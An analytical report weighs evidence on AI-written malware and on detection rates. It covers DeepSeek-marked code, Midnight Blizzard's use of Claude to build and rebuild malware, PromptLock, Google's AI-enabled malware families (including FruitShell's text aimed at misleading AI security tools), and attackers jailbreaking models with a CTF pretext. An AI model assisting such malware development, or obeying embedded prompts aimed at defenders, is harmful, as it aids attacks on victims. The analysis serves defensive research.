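Some traces are much stronger evidence of AI use than others. When DeepSeek's chatbot searches the web, it inserts numbered citation markers into its answers, and Arctic Wolf found such markers inside malicious code. The obvious explanation is that somebody pasted in an answer from DeepSeek. An emoji is weaker evidence because people type emojis too. Kaye cautions that code with the signs she describes doesn't always come from a model.

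File names are also weak evidence, since anyone can put "deepseek" in one. Arctic Wolf reports that more than half the files in a subset it reviewed by hand had names starting with "deepseek". But it favoured files with "distinctive attribution markers" when choosing scripts for manual analysis, which may explain much of this result.

Arctic Wolf also attributes a surge in malware to DeepSeek's R1 model, released on 20 January 2025. Its monthly counts rise from 155 files in February 2025 to 1,441 in March, then move between 1,321 and 2,454 without a steady trend. The evidence for a surge is one low month at the start of the collection period, and that month may be incomplete. Without counts from before the release, it isn't possible to tell whether R1 affected the amount of malware.

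Automatic detectors of AI-written code are not a reliable alternative. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (Djire, 2026) tested several on human and AI solutions to 18 ordinary programming problems. Two dedicated detectors, DetectCodeGPT and GPT-Sniffer, labelled almost everything as AI-written, so they were right half the time only because half the code in each comparison came from a model. General-purpose models did better in some cases. When asked directly who had written the code, GPT-5-mini was right between 76% and 96% of the time, depending on which AI system wrote the AI solutions. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy ranged from 33%, which is worse than guessing at random, to 71%.

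Djire attributes the dedicated detectors' failure to changes in the models that write code, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-Sniffer was designed to recognise ChatGPT's code and failed on that too. None of the code was malware, and the exact percentages are uncertain because only 18 of the programs were human-written.

If AI-written malware were uncommon, even a good detector could be wrong about many of the files it labels AI-written. Suppose 100 of 1,000 malicious files are AI-written, and a detector correctly labels 90% of the AI-written files and 90% of the human-written ones. It would label 90 AI-written files correctly but also mislabel 90 of the 900 human-written files, so half of the files it labels AI-written would have been written by people.

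The best laboratory results are for the easier problem of identifying which model wrote a program already known to be AI-generated. Tihanyi and Cherif (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, collected 50,000 programs from 20 language models and trained a classifier to do this. It was right 88.5% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing, and the method still worked after the researchers removed comments. This is good evidence that models have recognisable styles beyond their comments. However, the test included no programs written by people, and real malware may combine a model's code with the criminal's own changes and examples copied from the internet.

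Researchers who use detectors on real code are therefore cautious about what they claim. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) calls its method a "detector-based proxy analysis" and describes code only as likely to be AI-generated. It found that the amount of such code was falling in active repositories, but the detectors' output alone can't show whether programmers were using AI less or the detectors were recognising its code less well.

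Even if a citation marker proved that DeepSeek wrote a program, it would not measure how much DeepSeek helped the attacker, who might have been able to write the same program without it.

### The percentages as counts

The table gives approximate file counts calculated from Arctic Wolf's rounded percentages. The middle row is what remains after subtracting the other two detection results.

| Result | Share | Files |
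|---|---|---|
| No detections when collected | 39% | about 8,709 |
| 1 to 39 detections | 45% | about 10,049 |
| 40 or more detections | 16% | about 3,573 |
| Linked to known attacks or groups | 1.4% | about 313 |

Arctic Wolf attributes the overwhelming majority of the files to "unknown or lower-skill actors". This combines two very different categories, since failing to connect a file with a known group doesn't show that its author was unskilled. Arctic Wolf also points out that AI-generated code makes such connections harder to find.

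The 1.4% share is not unusually low, either. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) built *EMBER2024*, a collection of 3.2 million files, half of them malicious, for testing malware classifiers. They could tag 16,170 of the roughly 1.6 million malicious files, or 1.0%, with a threat group. The comparison is rough because they took these tags from antivirus labels, while Arctic Wolf used its own tracking of groups. Still, it suggests that analysts can rarely link a file to a known group, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

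### What a file with no detections may be

Arctic Wolf takes the 39% as a sign that much of the malware is "structurally new". That is probably true of some files, because signatures work poorly against newly written malware.

Arctic Wolf also found a small number of files that could never have run as intended, including scripts that tried to load Mimikatz, a Windows program for stealing passwords, as if it were part of Python. These scripts crashed before doing anything malicious, so an antivirus engine that ignored them did no harm. A program called deepseek_rootkit can spread from machine to machine, but bugs prevent it from working as a rootkit, a tool that hides an intruder's presence.

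A file with no detections may also be harmless. If 5,000 of the 8,709 undetected files were harmless and every other file in the collection was malicious, the engines would have missed 3,709 of 17,331 malicious files, or 21%, about half the headline figure. Arctic Wolf doesn't report enough to show whether 5,000 is much too high or too low.

Some of the collection is more than junk, though. Several malware families contained credentials for Telegram bots that were still live when Arctic Wolf collected them, which suggests that someone was using the malware or preparing to. Another family, NyxStealer, is a commercial information stealer that has gone through six generations. Arctic Wolf doesn't say how many engines flagged these files.

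Two earlier studies show how much the meaning of the 39% depends on the kind of files scanned. Van Liebergen and colleagues found that 53% of files new to VirusTotal had no detections on their first scan, and this group included ordinary, harmless software. Compared with that figure, 39% is unremarkable. In *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making*, Haq, Abhishta and colleagues (2024) examined 635,478 samples that security researchers had already shared as malware. More than 60% of the engines flagged about two-thirds of those samples.

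Only 16% of the files in Arctic Wolf's collection had 40 or more detections (about 57% of engines, if the service had 70). The files were therefore either much harder to recognise than typical known malware or less likely to be malware at all. Age probably also contributes, because vendors had had more time to deal with many of the samples Haq and colleagues used.

Arctic Wolf doesn't name the scanning service, but a count of 40 or more implies one with many engines, such as VirusTotal. Arctic Wolf describes the engines as signature-based, but Joyce and colleagues explain that VirusTotal's engines also use heuristics and machine learning. If Arctic Wolf used these engines, a malicious file with no detections had evaded more than signature matching.

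### Verdicts weeks later

Vendors' updates can also change a file's verdict from one month to the next. Joyce and colleagues found 6,315 files that no engine on VirusTotal flagged at first but that at least five unrelated engines flagged in a second scan 30 or more days later. They labelled a file harmless only if no engine flagged it in either scan. Arctic Wolf does not report a second scan of its 8,709 files, so the number that the engines would have flagged a month later is unknown.

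Van Liebergen and colleagues identified about 600,000 files that had no detections at first and at least four later. For half of them, this happened within seven days, but some took much longer, which raised the average to almost 24 days. These files made up 0.3% of all new files. The researchers consider this a conservative estimate because they had just one scan report for 82% of the files in their data, so they couldn't see whether those verdicts changed later.

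Waiting improves detection of known malware only modestly. Haq and colleagues checked the scan results of 1,500 recent samples every day for 90 days. The average share of engines that flagged a sample rose from about 64% to 69% in the first 30 days and then stayed almost flat. Some families remained hard to detect throughout. Waiting a month therefore resolves some doubtful cases, but a file that still has no detections could be malware that every engine misses.

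Verdicts can also change back. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues had 65 engines scan 14,423 files daily for more than a year. More than half of the verdict changes reversed the next day. After 50 days, only about 9% of the files had settled, meaning no engine changed its verdict on them again before the study ended. *Maat* similarly reports that only 15% of the Android apps in one dataset kept exactly the same set of verdicts over two weeks in April 2019.

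Most of these changes don't matter if a researcher combines the engines sensibly. Zhu and colleagues found that the overall verdict was fairly stable when they required agreement from any number of engines from two to 39, but much less stable when they required only one, or 40. Arctic Wolf's results use those two cut-offs. A single new detection takes a file out of the 39% that no engine detected, and a file detected by exactly 40 engines drops out of the 16% if it loses one detection. In a collection this large, changes in opposite directions would partly cancel out, so the percentages are probably steadier than the verdicts on individual files.

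### "The majority" in the laboratory

Arctic Wolf also ran some of the files in a secure laboratory to test its own software. The company reports that Aurora Protect, the part of its endpoint product that tries to stop malware before it runs, blocked "the majority of samples pre-execution". It does not say what percentage was blocked, how many files it tested, or how it chose them.

Aurora Focus, the company's EDR software, detected suspicious behaviour from some of the malware after it started running. It may have caught files that Aurora Protect let through, but Arctic Wolf doesn't report how many files got past both. It also doesn't report how Aurora Protect did on files that had no detections when collected, which would have shown whether the product detects malware that the other engines miss or mostly blocks the same files they do.

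Aurora Protect has an option that blocks all scripts from running, and Arctic Wolf doesn't state whether it was on for the test. With it on, the product can stop a malicious script without recognising it as malicious, and would also stop an administrator's harmless script. The study didn't test harmless files, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

Arctic Wolf reports that "signature-based" antivirus software failed to detect 39% of the files, while its own product blocked a majority of those it was tested on. The company has a commercial interest in this contrast, which may be real, but the two tests differed. The antivirus result covers the full collection, with each file scanned on the day the company gathered it. Arctic Wolf tested its own product in a laboratory on an unspecified subset, using what it calls its latest machine-learning models, which may have had months more training data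 than the engines in the original scans.

### Why 39% undetected is compatible with 12 out of 12

The two companies counted different files, used different products and recorded the results at different moments.

| | Arctic Wolf | Unit 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 22,331 in malware repositories that matched rules for traces of AI | 12 of 405 listed files, found on customers' computers |
| Product | Many antivirus engines scanning a file | Cortex XDR, which also watches what a program does |
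| Moment | When Arctic Wolf collected the file | Any time in the records, which end in June 2025 |
| Result | 39% had no detections | All 12 had at least one alert |

The difference in files alone may explain the results. Arctic Wolf's collection includes broken scripts and probably some harmless ones, which a security product has little reason to flag. Unit 42 judged all 12 of its files to be criminal malware, and they came from a list that favoured malware somebody had already recognised. Arctic Wolf's method has an advantage here because a file could match its rules even if every engine had missed it.

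The products also differed, though an online scan can catch more than desktop software. Zhu and colleagues compared 36 vendors' desktop products with the same vendors' engines on VirusTotal. The malicious files were new variants of known ransomware. All 36 products gave some verdicts that differed from those of their VirusTotal engines, and for 25 vendors the VirusTotal engine caught more of the malware. The study compared only file scans, so it doesn't show what the desktop products would have done once the ransomware started encrypting documents. If Cortex XDR has an advantage over an online scan, it probably comes from observing behaviour and continuing to check a file after the first scan.

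Recipe Lister, the most widespread of the 12 files, shows how the same file could correctly count as a miss in one study and a detection in the other. Unit 42 reports that the first check, which examines a file without running it, initially failed to flag the program. Behavioural analysis then raised suspicion, and the program was blocked after the company's cloud service tested a copy and returned its verdict. Unit 42 recorded the alerts and counted the file as detected, but a researcher who recorded only the first check would have counted it as undetected.

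The 39% is therefore more relevant to an organisation that relies on file scanning alone, such as a mail filter that never runs attachments, though it may overstate what such a filter misses. Unit 42's result is more relevant to a company with EDR but comes from far fewer cases. The studies would conflict only if Cortex XDR had missed a large share of Arctic Wolf's working malware, or if ordinary engines could easily have recognised nearly all of both Unit 42's files and Arctic Wolf's working files from the start. Neither company reports results that would test this, and none of the seven hashes that Arctic Wolf published for reference is among Unit 42's 12.

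## Two investigated intrusions, by Huntress and by Anthropic

An investigation of a single intrusion can follow an attacker from the first login to the theft of data, which neither Unit 42 nor Arctic Wolf does. It can also be published much sooner. Huntress, a security company that monitors its customers' computers, investigated an intrusion of 3 June 2026 and published its findings five weeks later. In September, Anthropic published a report on hackers it links to Russian intelligence, based on how they had used its model Claude.

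### The intrusion of 3 June

According to Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, the attacker already had a working username and password and probably came in through the victim's VPN. They then logged in to a Windows server and started mapping Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing the accounts and computers on a company network.

| When | What the attacker did | Tool |
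|---|---|---|
| Start | Logged in to a server with stolen credentials | Remote desktop, a normal Windows feature |
| Within minutes | Listed the network's users, computers and groups | A script with signs of AI authorship |
| About half an hour later | Apparently copied data out | s5cmd, a legitimate program for Amazon's cloud storage |
| Afterwards | Looked for more shared folders | SharpShares, a known attack tool |

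Everything except the script was conventional. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* lists s5cmd among the legitimate tools that ransomware groups abuse. It also concludes that most AI-enabled attacks in the first half of 2026 added to existing methods rather than replacing them.

Huntress calls the script "undeniably AI-generated", which is a little strong, but the evidence is good. The script's title was "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED", which suggests somebody kept pasting error messages into a chatbot until the code ran. The script tried five ways of finding the network's main server and wrote a neat web page summarising the results. It also contained an example server name that the attacker had forgotten to replace. Together these details point to a model, though the placeholder alone could have come from a website template. Huntress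 doesn't name the model or quote any prompts.

Huntress analysts Jevon Ang and Dray Agha rebuilt the script from PowerShell logs the company had collected, according to IT Security Guru's *Huntress Uncovers ‘Vibe-Coded’ Malware Used to Map Active Directory Environments* (2026). PowerShell is Windows' scripting language, and Windows can log the text of PowerShell scripts as they run.

So telemetry certainly captured the mapping stage, but it's much less clear when anyone noticed. Huntress shows its log-monitoring product identifying the attacker's methods, but doesn't report which step set off an alert, or when. TechRadar's *Vibe coded threats shift again* reports that the attackers were "detected and removed" after they ran the later tools, but Huntress's own account does not state this. Huntress writes that the attacker went back for more after "securing the initial payload", which suggests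 that some data had already left the network. A table of detection outcomes could correctly list this intrusion as detected even if the victim lost the data.

### Why a hash search would not find the script

A search by file hash checks files against a list of those already collected. Huntress thinks this script had never existed before and will probably never appear again in the same form, so no list could have included it. Publishing its hash afterwards helps only if someone reuses an identical copy. Even the analysts' rebuilt version may have a different hash from the original, because a log preserves a script's text but not necessarily details such as the file's encoding.

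Unit 42's search for 405 known hashes would have found nothing even if the victim had been a Palo Alto Networks customer. If attackers switch from shared tools to one-off scripts, a count of known files on customers' machines could fall while attackers' use of AI rises.

A security product may still detect a file that is missing from a hash list. Mascellino (2026), in *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack*, reported that hashes and signatures were "useless against it", but Huntress argued only in general terms that one-off scripts defeat such checks. Huntress doesn't report whether antivirus software on the server scanned this script, or with what result.

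Reading cases individually can also show that a count is too high. Sophos reviewed its casework for the year to 29 June 2026, in which 86 cases were tagged as involving AI. It confirmed that attackers had used AI in only 34 of them, and its analysts found four more cases through their investigations.

### What the model may have saved the attacker

Ready-made tools for mapping Active Directory have existed for years, so the attacker didn't need a model to get a list of users. Huntress names one of these tools, SharpHound, and says security products recognise it instantly. The most obvious benefit a model could have offered was therefore a tool with no known signature. But the attacker later ran SharpShares, which is also well known, so avoiding recognition doesn't seem to have been a priority.

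The attacker may have used the model because it was the easiest option, especially if they were used to asking a chatbot for everything. In that case, the model would have been convenient but would have changed the outcome very little.

The script also gave defenders more to find. Huntress describes it as noisy, and it wrote ten files before zipping them up. Huntress nevertheless warns in its conclusion that AI lets unskilled criminals produce "evasive tooling". The two descriptions are compatible only if "evasive" means that the tool is not on any list of known files.

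If the attacker would otherwise have used SharpHound and got the same list, the model gave almost no uplift in this intrusion. But if the server's antivirus software would have blocked SharpHound and raised an alert, the model may have made the theft possible. Huntress says AI lets attackers move faster, but it doesn't compare the half hour between mapping and copying with the same interval in similar intrusions without an AI-written script.

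### Midnight Blizzard, from February to September

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a much larger operation. Anthropic says its evidence is consistent with public reporting that links the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, a group the US and UK governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, including ministries, embassies and drone companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The hackers used Claude to research targets, set up phishing, run commands on victims' systems and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable or Mythos.

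Two other companies had records of the malware. Microsoft (2026) had already described part of the operation, in which the hackers interfered with hotel Wi-Fi to reach travellers. ReversingLabs, which sells malware analysis, said after Anthropic's report that it had identified and classified the malware weeks earlier.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to August 2026 | Period covering all the hacking cases in Anthropic's report | Anthropic |
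| February 2026 | The group is running AI-assisted phishing | Microsoft |
| Early May | It begins redirecting traffic on hotel Wi-Fi | Microsoft |
| 3 July | First sighting of CornFlake, which gives attackers remote control | Microsoft |
| 10 July | First sighting of ChocoShell, which steals passwords and login sessions | Microsoft |
| 16 July | Some of the hotel Wi-Fi pages now lead to phishing for Microsoft accounts | Microsoft |
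| 23 July | The security company ReliaQuest reports part of the campaign | Microsoft |
| 31 July | Microsoft publishes its findings, including two file hashes | Microsoft |
| Weeks before 10 September | ReversingLabs classifies the malware | ReversingLabs |
| 10 September | Anthropic publishes its report | Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* |

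The timeline makes ReversingLabs' statement less impressive. Nearly six weeks passed between Microsoft's publication and Anthropic's, so a company that classified the malware in mid-August would have been weeks ahead of Anthropic but would already have had Microsoft's hashes. Classifying the files in early July would be an achievement. In either case, classifying a file in an analysis service does not mean stopping it on a diplomat's laptop, and a victim would care more about the date of the first infection than the date of Anthropic's report.

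A count of malware files would also miss months of the group's activity. Microsoft published hashes for two files, both of which it first saw in July, but it dates the group's AI-assisted phishing to February. For more than four months, the group was stealing access to email accounts, which doesn't require putting a malicious file on the victim's computer.

### What Anthropic and the security companies could each see

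Anthropic had the group's requests and Claude's outputs. These included plans against organisations the group had not yet attacked, which no security company's telemetry could have shown. They also included some detection outcomes as observed by the group, which used Claude to track whether security products were flagging its malware. If malware ran on a victim's machine without Claude's involvement, Anthropic would not normally know whether it triggered an alert or whether anybody responded.

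The security companies had the files and records of what they did. Microsoft lists Defender alerts for most stages of the attack, from the first download to the theft of passwords. The list shows which alerts the product can raise, but not how often it raised them or whether it did so before the theft. Microsoft also warns that other attackers can trigger its general alert for this group.

The security companies couldn't establish who or what had written the files. Microsoft judged from ChocoShell's consistent style and detailed comments that its author "might have" used AI. ReversingLabs received five builds of a stager, a small program that fetches the main malware, and acknowledged that its data "cannot show whether AI produced it". Anthropic could be much more definite because it had watched the group use Claude to rebuild malware.

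Joining the two kinds of record can therefore show whether a model wrote a file, which ordinary telemetry doesn't record, and what happened when the file arrived, which the developer doesn't know. Researchers could then work out what share of the AI-written builds a product blocked on arrival, and how long the attacker took to replace a build that the product caught. Neither Anthropic nor Microsoft has published figures like these for Midnight Blizzard. The two companies did exchange some information, since Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation.

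Matching records across companies takes work even when they cooperate. Anthropic lists a Windows program called CloudSyncSvc, and Microsoft's CornFlake installs itself as "Cloud Sync Service". The two are probably the same or closely related, but a similar name is weaker evidence than a matching hash. Other companies can compare their own telemetry with the technical indicators Anthropic published with its report.

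In the Huntress case, if the attacker used a commercial chatbot, its developer might be able to find the conversation by searching for the script's odd title. But the attacker may have run an open-weight model on their own computer, in which case no developer has a record of it.

The records that developers publish are also selective. Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable ones, not typical misuse, and Martin points out that the report gives no overall figures for misuse. In a separate analysis of 832 attackers' accounts, however, Anthropic found that 560 (67.3%) had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 54 (6.5%) had used it to move deeper into a network. These figures don't measure how much of the malware worked or how much of it security products stopped.

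Martin quotes David Agranovich, who works on adversarial security at Google, as saying that the public knows about the Claude cases only because Anthropic investigated them. Agranovich expects companies to stop sharing such findings unless somebody encourages or requires them to. A developer that publishes nothing could look safer than Anthropic simply because nobody hears about its cases.

### How long a detection rate stays valid

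Some criminals test their tools against commercial security products before using them, so detection rates can fall over time. An attacker who learns that a product has caught a tool has a reason to change the tool, whereas a puzzle used to score a model stays the same after the model solves it. Unit 42's result of 12 out of 12 may therefore be accurate for those files but a poor guide to what the same people wrote next.

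Anthropic argues that AI has shifted the burden of this contest onto defenders. Attackers used to need time to replace a tool once a security company learned to recognise it, and Midnight Blizzard used Claude to automate much of that work. Anthropic adds that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past traditional detections faster than defenders develop them. That qualification matters because Anthropic doesn't report what share of the group's rebuilt malware went undetected on victims' computers.

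The five builds ReversingLabs reported appeared within 25 days, or roughly one every six days if they were evenly spaced. That is quick, but a human programmer could keep up that pace. ReversingLabs couldn't compare it with the same group's pace without a model, so it can't tell how much of the speed came from AI.

The five builds also suggest that some kinds of detection stay effective longer than others. Each build had its own hash, but ReversingLabs found only two variants when it grouped them by similarity rather than by exact match. Anthropic's warning likewise concerns defences that rely on "static detections alone", such as signatures, and behavioural detection may stay effective longer. Detection rates can also rise, because defenders update their products. A developer that wants to know what would happen if it released a model today therefore can't learn much from a detection rate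 without a date and a product version.

### Whether the Midnight Blizzard case shows uplift

Anthropic looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but it observed these attackers only while they were using AI. It believes that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Anthropic is well placed to make that estimate because it saw how much of the work Claude did, but the estimate is still an expert's judgement about a hypothetical case.

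That judgement is also harder to accept for Midnight Blizzard than for the lone hackers in the same report, because an intelligence service already has skilled operators. Microsoft traces the group's use of this kind of account phishing to August 2024 and says the technique "does not appear fundamentally novel". AI more likely gives the group throughput uplift, meaning more of the same attacks with fewer people.

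The closest thing to a control would be a comparison with the group's own record from 2025, but neither company has published one. If Microsoft's telemetry showed, say, ten victims a month in 2025 and forty a month in 2026, the increase would be some evidence that AI helped. It would not isolate AI's effect, since the group may have hired more people or already been using a model in 2025. The group had also compromised at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotels, which would have put many more travellers within its reach with or without Claude.

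Some of the clearest help that Claude gave would not appear in any detection record. Martin reports that the group stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days using Claude to work out how the system functioned. It recovered the system's design, components and suppliers, along with details of an unannounced product. An agency with enough engineers might have managed this without AI, though probably more slowly. The group analyzed the files after stealing them, so the drone maker's security software could not have detected the analysis.

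## Public warnings checked against detection, from PromptLock to Google's five families

Huntress and Anthropic investigated attacks that had already happened. Companies also publish warnings about AI malware that nobody has yet used against a victim. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced the first AI-powered ransomware, and in November Google reported five malware families that used AI in some way, two of them still experimental. Neither company reported how often existing security software caught the malware.

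### PromptLock

ESET (2025) announced PromptLock in a press release on 27 August. The program contained instructions for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which wrote the malicious code while the program ran. ESET called it "a potential turning point" in how criminals operate. In the same release, it described PromptLock as a proof of concept but called the threat "very real". ESET also mentioned that the instructions included a Bitcoin address reportedly linked to the currency's creator, Satoshi Nakamoto. This suggests that no criminal gang was behind the program, because a ransom would probably not have reached the attacker.

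ThaiCERT's *PromptLock* (2025), an alert from Thailand's computer emergency team, repeated the warning on 28 August. On 3 September, ESET (2025) added a note to its blog post saying that researchers behind an academic study had contacted it and that their prototype closely resembled the samples. Cybanetix's *PromptLock Malware Analysis Report* (2025) dates the public claim of authorship, by researchers at New York University (NYU), to 5 September. The researchers had uploaded the program to VirusTotal during their final tests, according to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*.

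Some of the corrections were wrong too. *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, from NYU's Tandon engineering school, says ESET learned the truth after two days, but ESET's note came a week after its press release. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reported that ESET had taken the files for functional ransomware made by malicious actors, but ESET had called PromptLock a proof of concept from the start. ESET made the smaller mistake of not knowing who had written the program.

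ESET's later statements are harder to defend. In September it said its findings "remain valid" because PromptLock was still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware, which is true if a laboratory prototype counts as a case. In a summary of its threat report for the second half of 2025, ESET wrote that AI-powered malware had "moved from theory to reality" with PromptLock, and did not mention NYU. When ESET presented the report, its spokesman Tony Anscombe said nobody had previously seen AI "being used in or during an attack", according to IT-Online, but nobody had used PromptLock in an attack either.

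#### What the prototype showed about detection

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes the ransomware that the NYU team built and tested. The team planted ten sensitive files on each of three simulated machines: a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. On average, the smaller of two models identified 63% of the planted files and the larger one 69%. The attack code then worked on 90% and 96%, respectively, of the files the models had chosen. Washington Square News (2025), NYU's student newspaper, reported that the models had identified 63% to 96% of the sensitive content, which seems to combine the two measures.

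Raz and colleagues claim that code which changes on every run makes traditional defences "ineffective", but their evidence for this is thin. They recorded the program's activity in a research sandbox, not on an office computer with a commercial EDR product, and found few of the usual signs of ransomware. They also explicitly excluded evading EDR and spreading across a network from their threat model. Although the model's code may change every time, the program that requests it is an ordinary file that security software can learn to recognise.

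Lead author Md Raz told CyberScoop that the upload initially got past all the major antivirus vendors. That isn't surprising for a new program, since van Liebergen and colleagues found that more than half of the files new to VirusTotal had no detections on their first scan. The upload did no harm because the program doesn't work outside the laboratory, according to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*. ESET's blog post lists detection names for seven PromptLock files, which shows that ESET had classified them by then, but not whether its software would have stopped them on a customer's computer a week earlier.

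### Google's five families

PromptLock appeared again on 5 November in Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), a report from the company's threat intelligence group. Google wrote that attackers were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations". In a short post the same day, Google (2025) described them more cautiously as "experimenting". Each description fits some of the malware families in the report.

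| Family | Purpose | Link to AI | Google's status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFlux | Runs a decoy installer and tries to spread to other drives | Asks Google's Gemini to rewrite its code | Experimental |
| PromptLock | Steals and encrypts files | Asks a model for attack code | Experimental |
| PromptSteal | Collects documents and system information | Asks the Chinese model Qwen for Windows commands | Observed in operations |
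| QuietVault | Steals developers' access tokens | Uses AI tools already on the victim's computer to find more secrets | Observed in operations |
| FruitShell | Gives an attacker remote control | Contains text meant to mislead AI-based security tools | Observed in operations |

Google does not describe FruitShell as using a model, and its prompts target the defender's AI. That leaves two families that use a model and have appeared in real operations. PromptSteal is the more important one because APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine. Google calls this its first observation of malware querying a language model in live operations.

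Google cautioned that malware of this kind was "still nascent" and that it was only starting to see such activity. PromptFlux still had unfinished features and had shown no ability to compromise a victim's network or device. O'Flaherty (2025) reported in *AI Autopsy* that John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said most of the malware was experimental but "a step forward from hypothetical".

Some coverage left out these qualifications. Geller (2025), in *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive*, wrote that at least five malware families use AI "to reinvent themselves and hide from defenders". In Google's descriptions, only PromptFlux uses a model to rewrite its own code, and its author had switched off that function. NYU's engineering school, in *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, said Google's findings confirmed that attackers were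 now creating malware similar to PromptLock. PromptLock was itself one of the five families, so the list has at most four independent examples.

### How well the malware worked

The Hacker News (2025) quoted security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who accused companies of "overblowing the significance of AI slop malware". He argued that PromptFlux's author had wrongly assumed Gemini would know how to get past antivirus software, and had included no check that the rewritten code worked. Google had acknowledged that the rewriting function was switched off but took its presence as evidence of what the author was trying to build. The two mainly disagreed about how much attention a broken prototype deserves, since Hutchins was right about what the program could do and Google was probably right about the author's intention.

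O'Flaherty's article is one of the few to include detection figures. Martin Kraemer of the security company KnowBe4 told her that more than a third of the leading scanners on VirusTotal flagged PromptLock. The article says more than half flagged QuietVault. Kraemer called PromptLock "easily detected", but if the share was just over a third, most of the scanners did not flag it. He also said Google had described PromptLock as being in a development and testing phase. Google said that about PromptFlux, so he may have confused the two. Even if the figures are right, a VirusTotal count is a poor guide to what a product would block on a customer's computer.

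David Sancho of Trend Micro considered the malware "not particularly more difficult to detect". He pointed out that a program that depends on an outside AI service has to contact that service, and a call to Gemini would stand out on a network where nobody uses Gemini. The malware also stops working if the provider cuts off access, which Google had already done.

This is a good argument about PromptFlux, but Sancho applied it to all the samples, and Google's table lists Gemini only for PromptFlux. PromptSteal reached Qwen through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and connecting to it would look normal at a company that develops AI software. PromptLock used an open-weight model that attackers can run on their own hardware, so no provider could cut off their access.

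Neither Google nor the researchers O'Flaherty interviewed gave a detection figure for PromptSteal, which a state hacking group had used in Ukraine. Most of the criticism concerned PromptFlux, which could not yet attack anybody, and PromptSteal got much less scrutiny. The critics showed that some of the malware was poor but left open whether defenders were catching the malware that mattered most.

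### What it costs to leave out existing defences

A company that reads such a warning may spend its money on the wrong thing. TechCentral.ie's *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* concluded that defenders need to replace traditional static detection tools. Michael Bell, who runs the security company Suzu Labs, told CPO Magazine that tools that rely only on pattern matching would become "almost useless" against all but the least skilled attackers once the technology matured. Both statements concern software that only inspects files, and a company that already has EDR might not need to buy anything. New malware scanners also would not stop an attacker who phones the help desk and asks for a password reset. Tony Gee, a consultant at 3B Data Security, told O'Flaherty that large companies still lose months of business this way.

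ESET's own threat report describes a growing number of programs built to disable EDR, which ESET takes as a sign that EDR remains a significant obstacle for ransomware groups. Criminals would have little reason to build such programs if AI had already made their malware undetectable.

Nobody quoted in this coverage measured how much money companies have wasted, so the amount is hard to estimate. Some purchases made for a bad reason are still useful, such as behavioural detection, which also helps against human-written malware. But sellers have a clear commercial interest in these warnings. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) warns of autonomous attacks and presents Google's own product for stopping them.

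A warning can also lead a developer to restrict a useful model. After a China-linked group got help from Gemini by pretending to take part in a CTF competition, Google strengthened the model and its filters to refuse such requests. Google acknowledged that the same questions would have been harmless from a real competitor, but its report does not estimate how many students and defenders the change affected. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need for a script like PromptFlux, which keeps rewriting itself to avoid antivirus software, so the trade-off is easier there than for general help with vulnerabilities. According to Recorded Future, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found in Firefox, compared with 22 after earlier tests with Claude Opus 4.6. A restriction that kept Mozilla from using the model would have left Firefox users less safe.

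Detection evidence could help a developer decide where restrictions are worth the inconvenience to honest users. If ordinary security software stops nearly everything criminals make with a certain kind of help, refusing that help does little good. The benefit also depends on what criminals would use instead. O'Flaherty reported that when Google launched its report, Billy Leonard of its threat intelligence group said safeguards had driven many attackers to models from the criminal underground. Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, found that criminals still relied on jailbreaking commercial models, which means tricking them into ignoring their safeguards. Stricter safeguards on commercial models would mostly inconvenience honest users if Leonard's account is closer to the truth, but they would be more useful if criminals still depend on those models.

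Danger ratings can also leave out whether defenders caught the tool. Google's "observed in operations" means that somebody used it, and Recorded Future rates AI malware by maturity, from experimentation towards full autonomy. Suppose attackers send two programs to 1,000 computers each, and security software blocks the first on 990 of them and the second on 200. The first infects 10 computers and the second infects 800, yet both count as observed in operations and could have the same maturity level. A developer who used these labels to decide which kind of misuse to tackle first would have no reason to start with the second.

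### Why warn before there are detection records

A warning that comes after the damage is much less useful. NYU researcher Meet Udeshi told Washington Square News that the work was meant to alert people to a new class of threats. Raz told CyberScoop it was "pretty good" that everyone had started talking about defences before criminals had such a tool. The attention also had practical results, such as an *Analytics Story* on PromptLock in the security company Splunk's library of detection material. It correctly labels the program a proof of concept.

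PromptLock is also an awkward example for anyone who wants detection results to come first. Apparently none of the major antivirus engines flagged the upload at the beginning, so if ESET had checked then, its announcement might have sounded more alarming. The announcement also seems to have brought out the truth, since PromptLock's authors contacted ESET about the findings.

A high detection rate on computers with well-configured EDR means little to the many organisations with weaker defences, such as a small hospital with an old antivirus program and nobody reading the alerts. For the hospital's staff, the useful part of the warning is that less skilled criminals may soon be able to do more, whatever the best products can catch.

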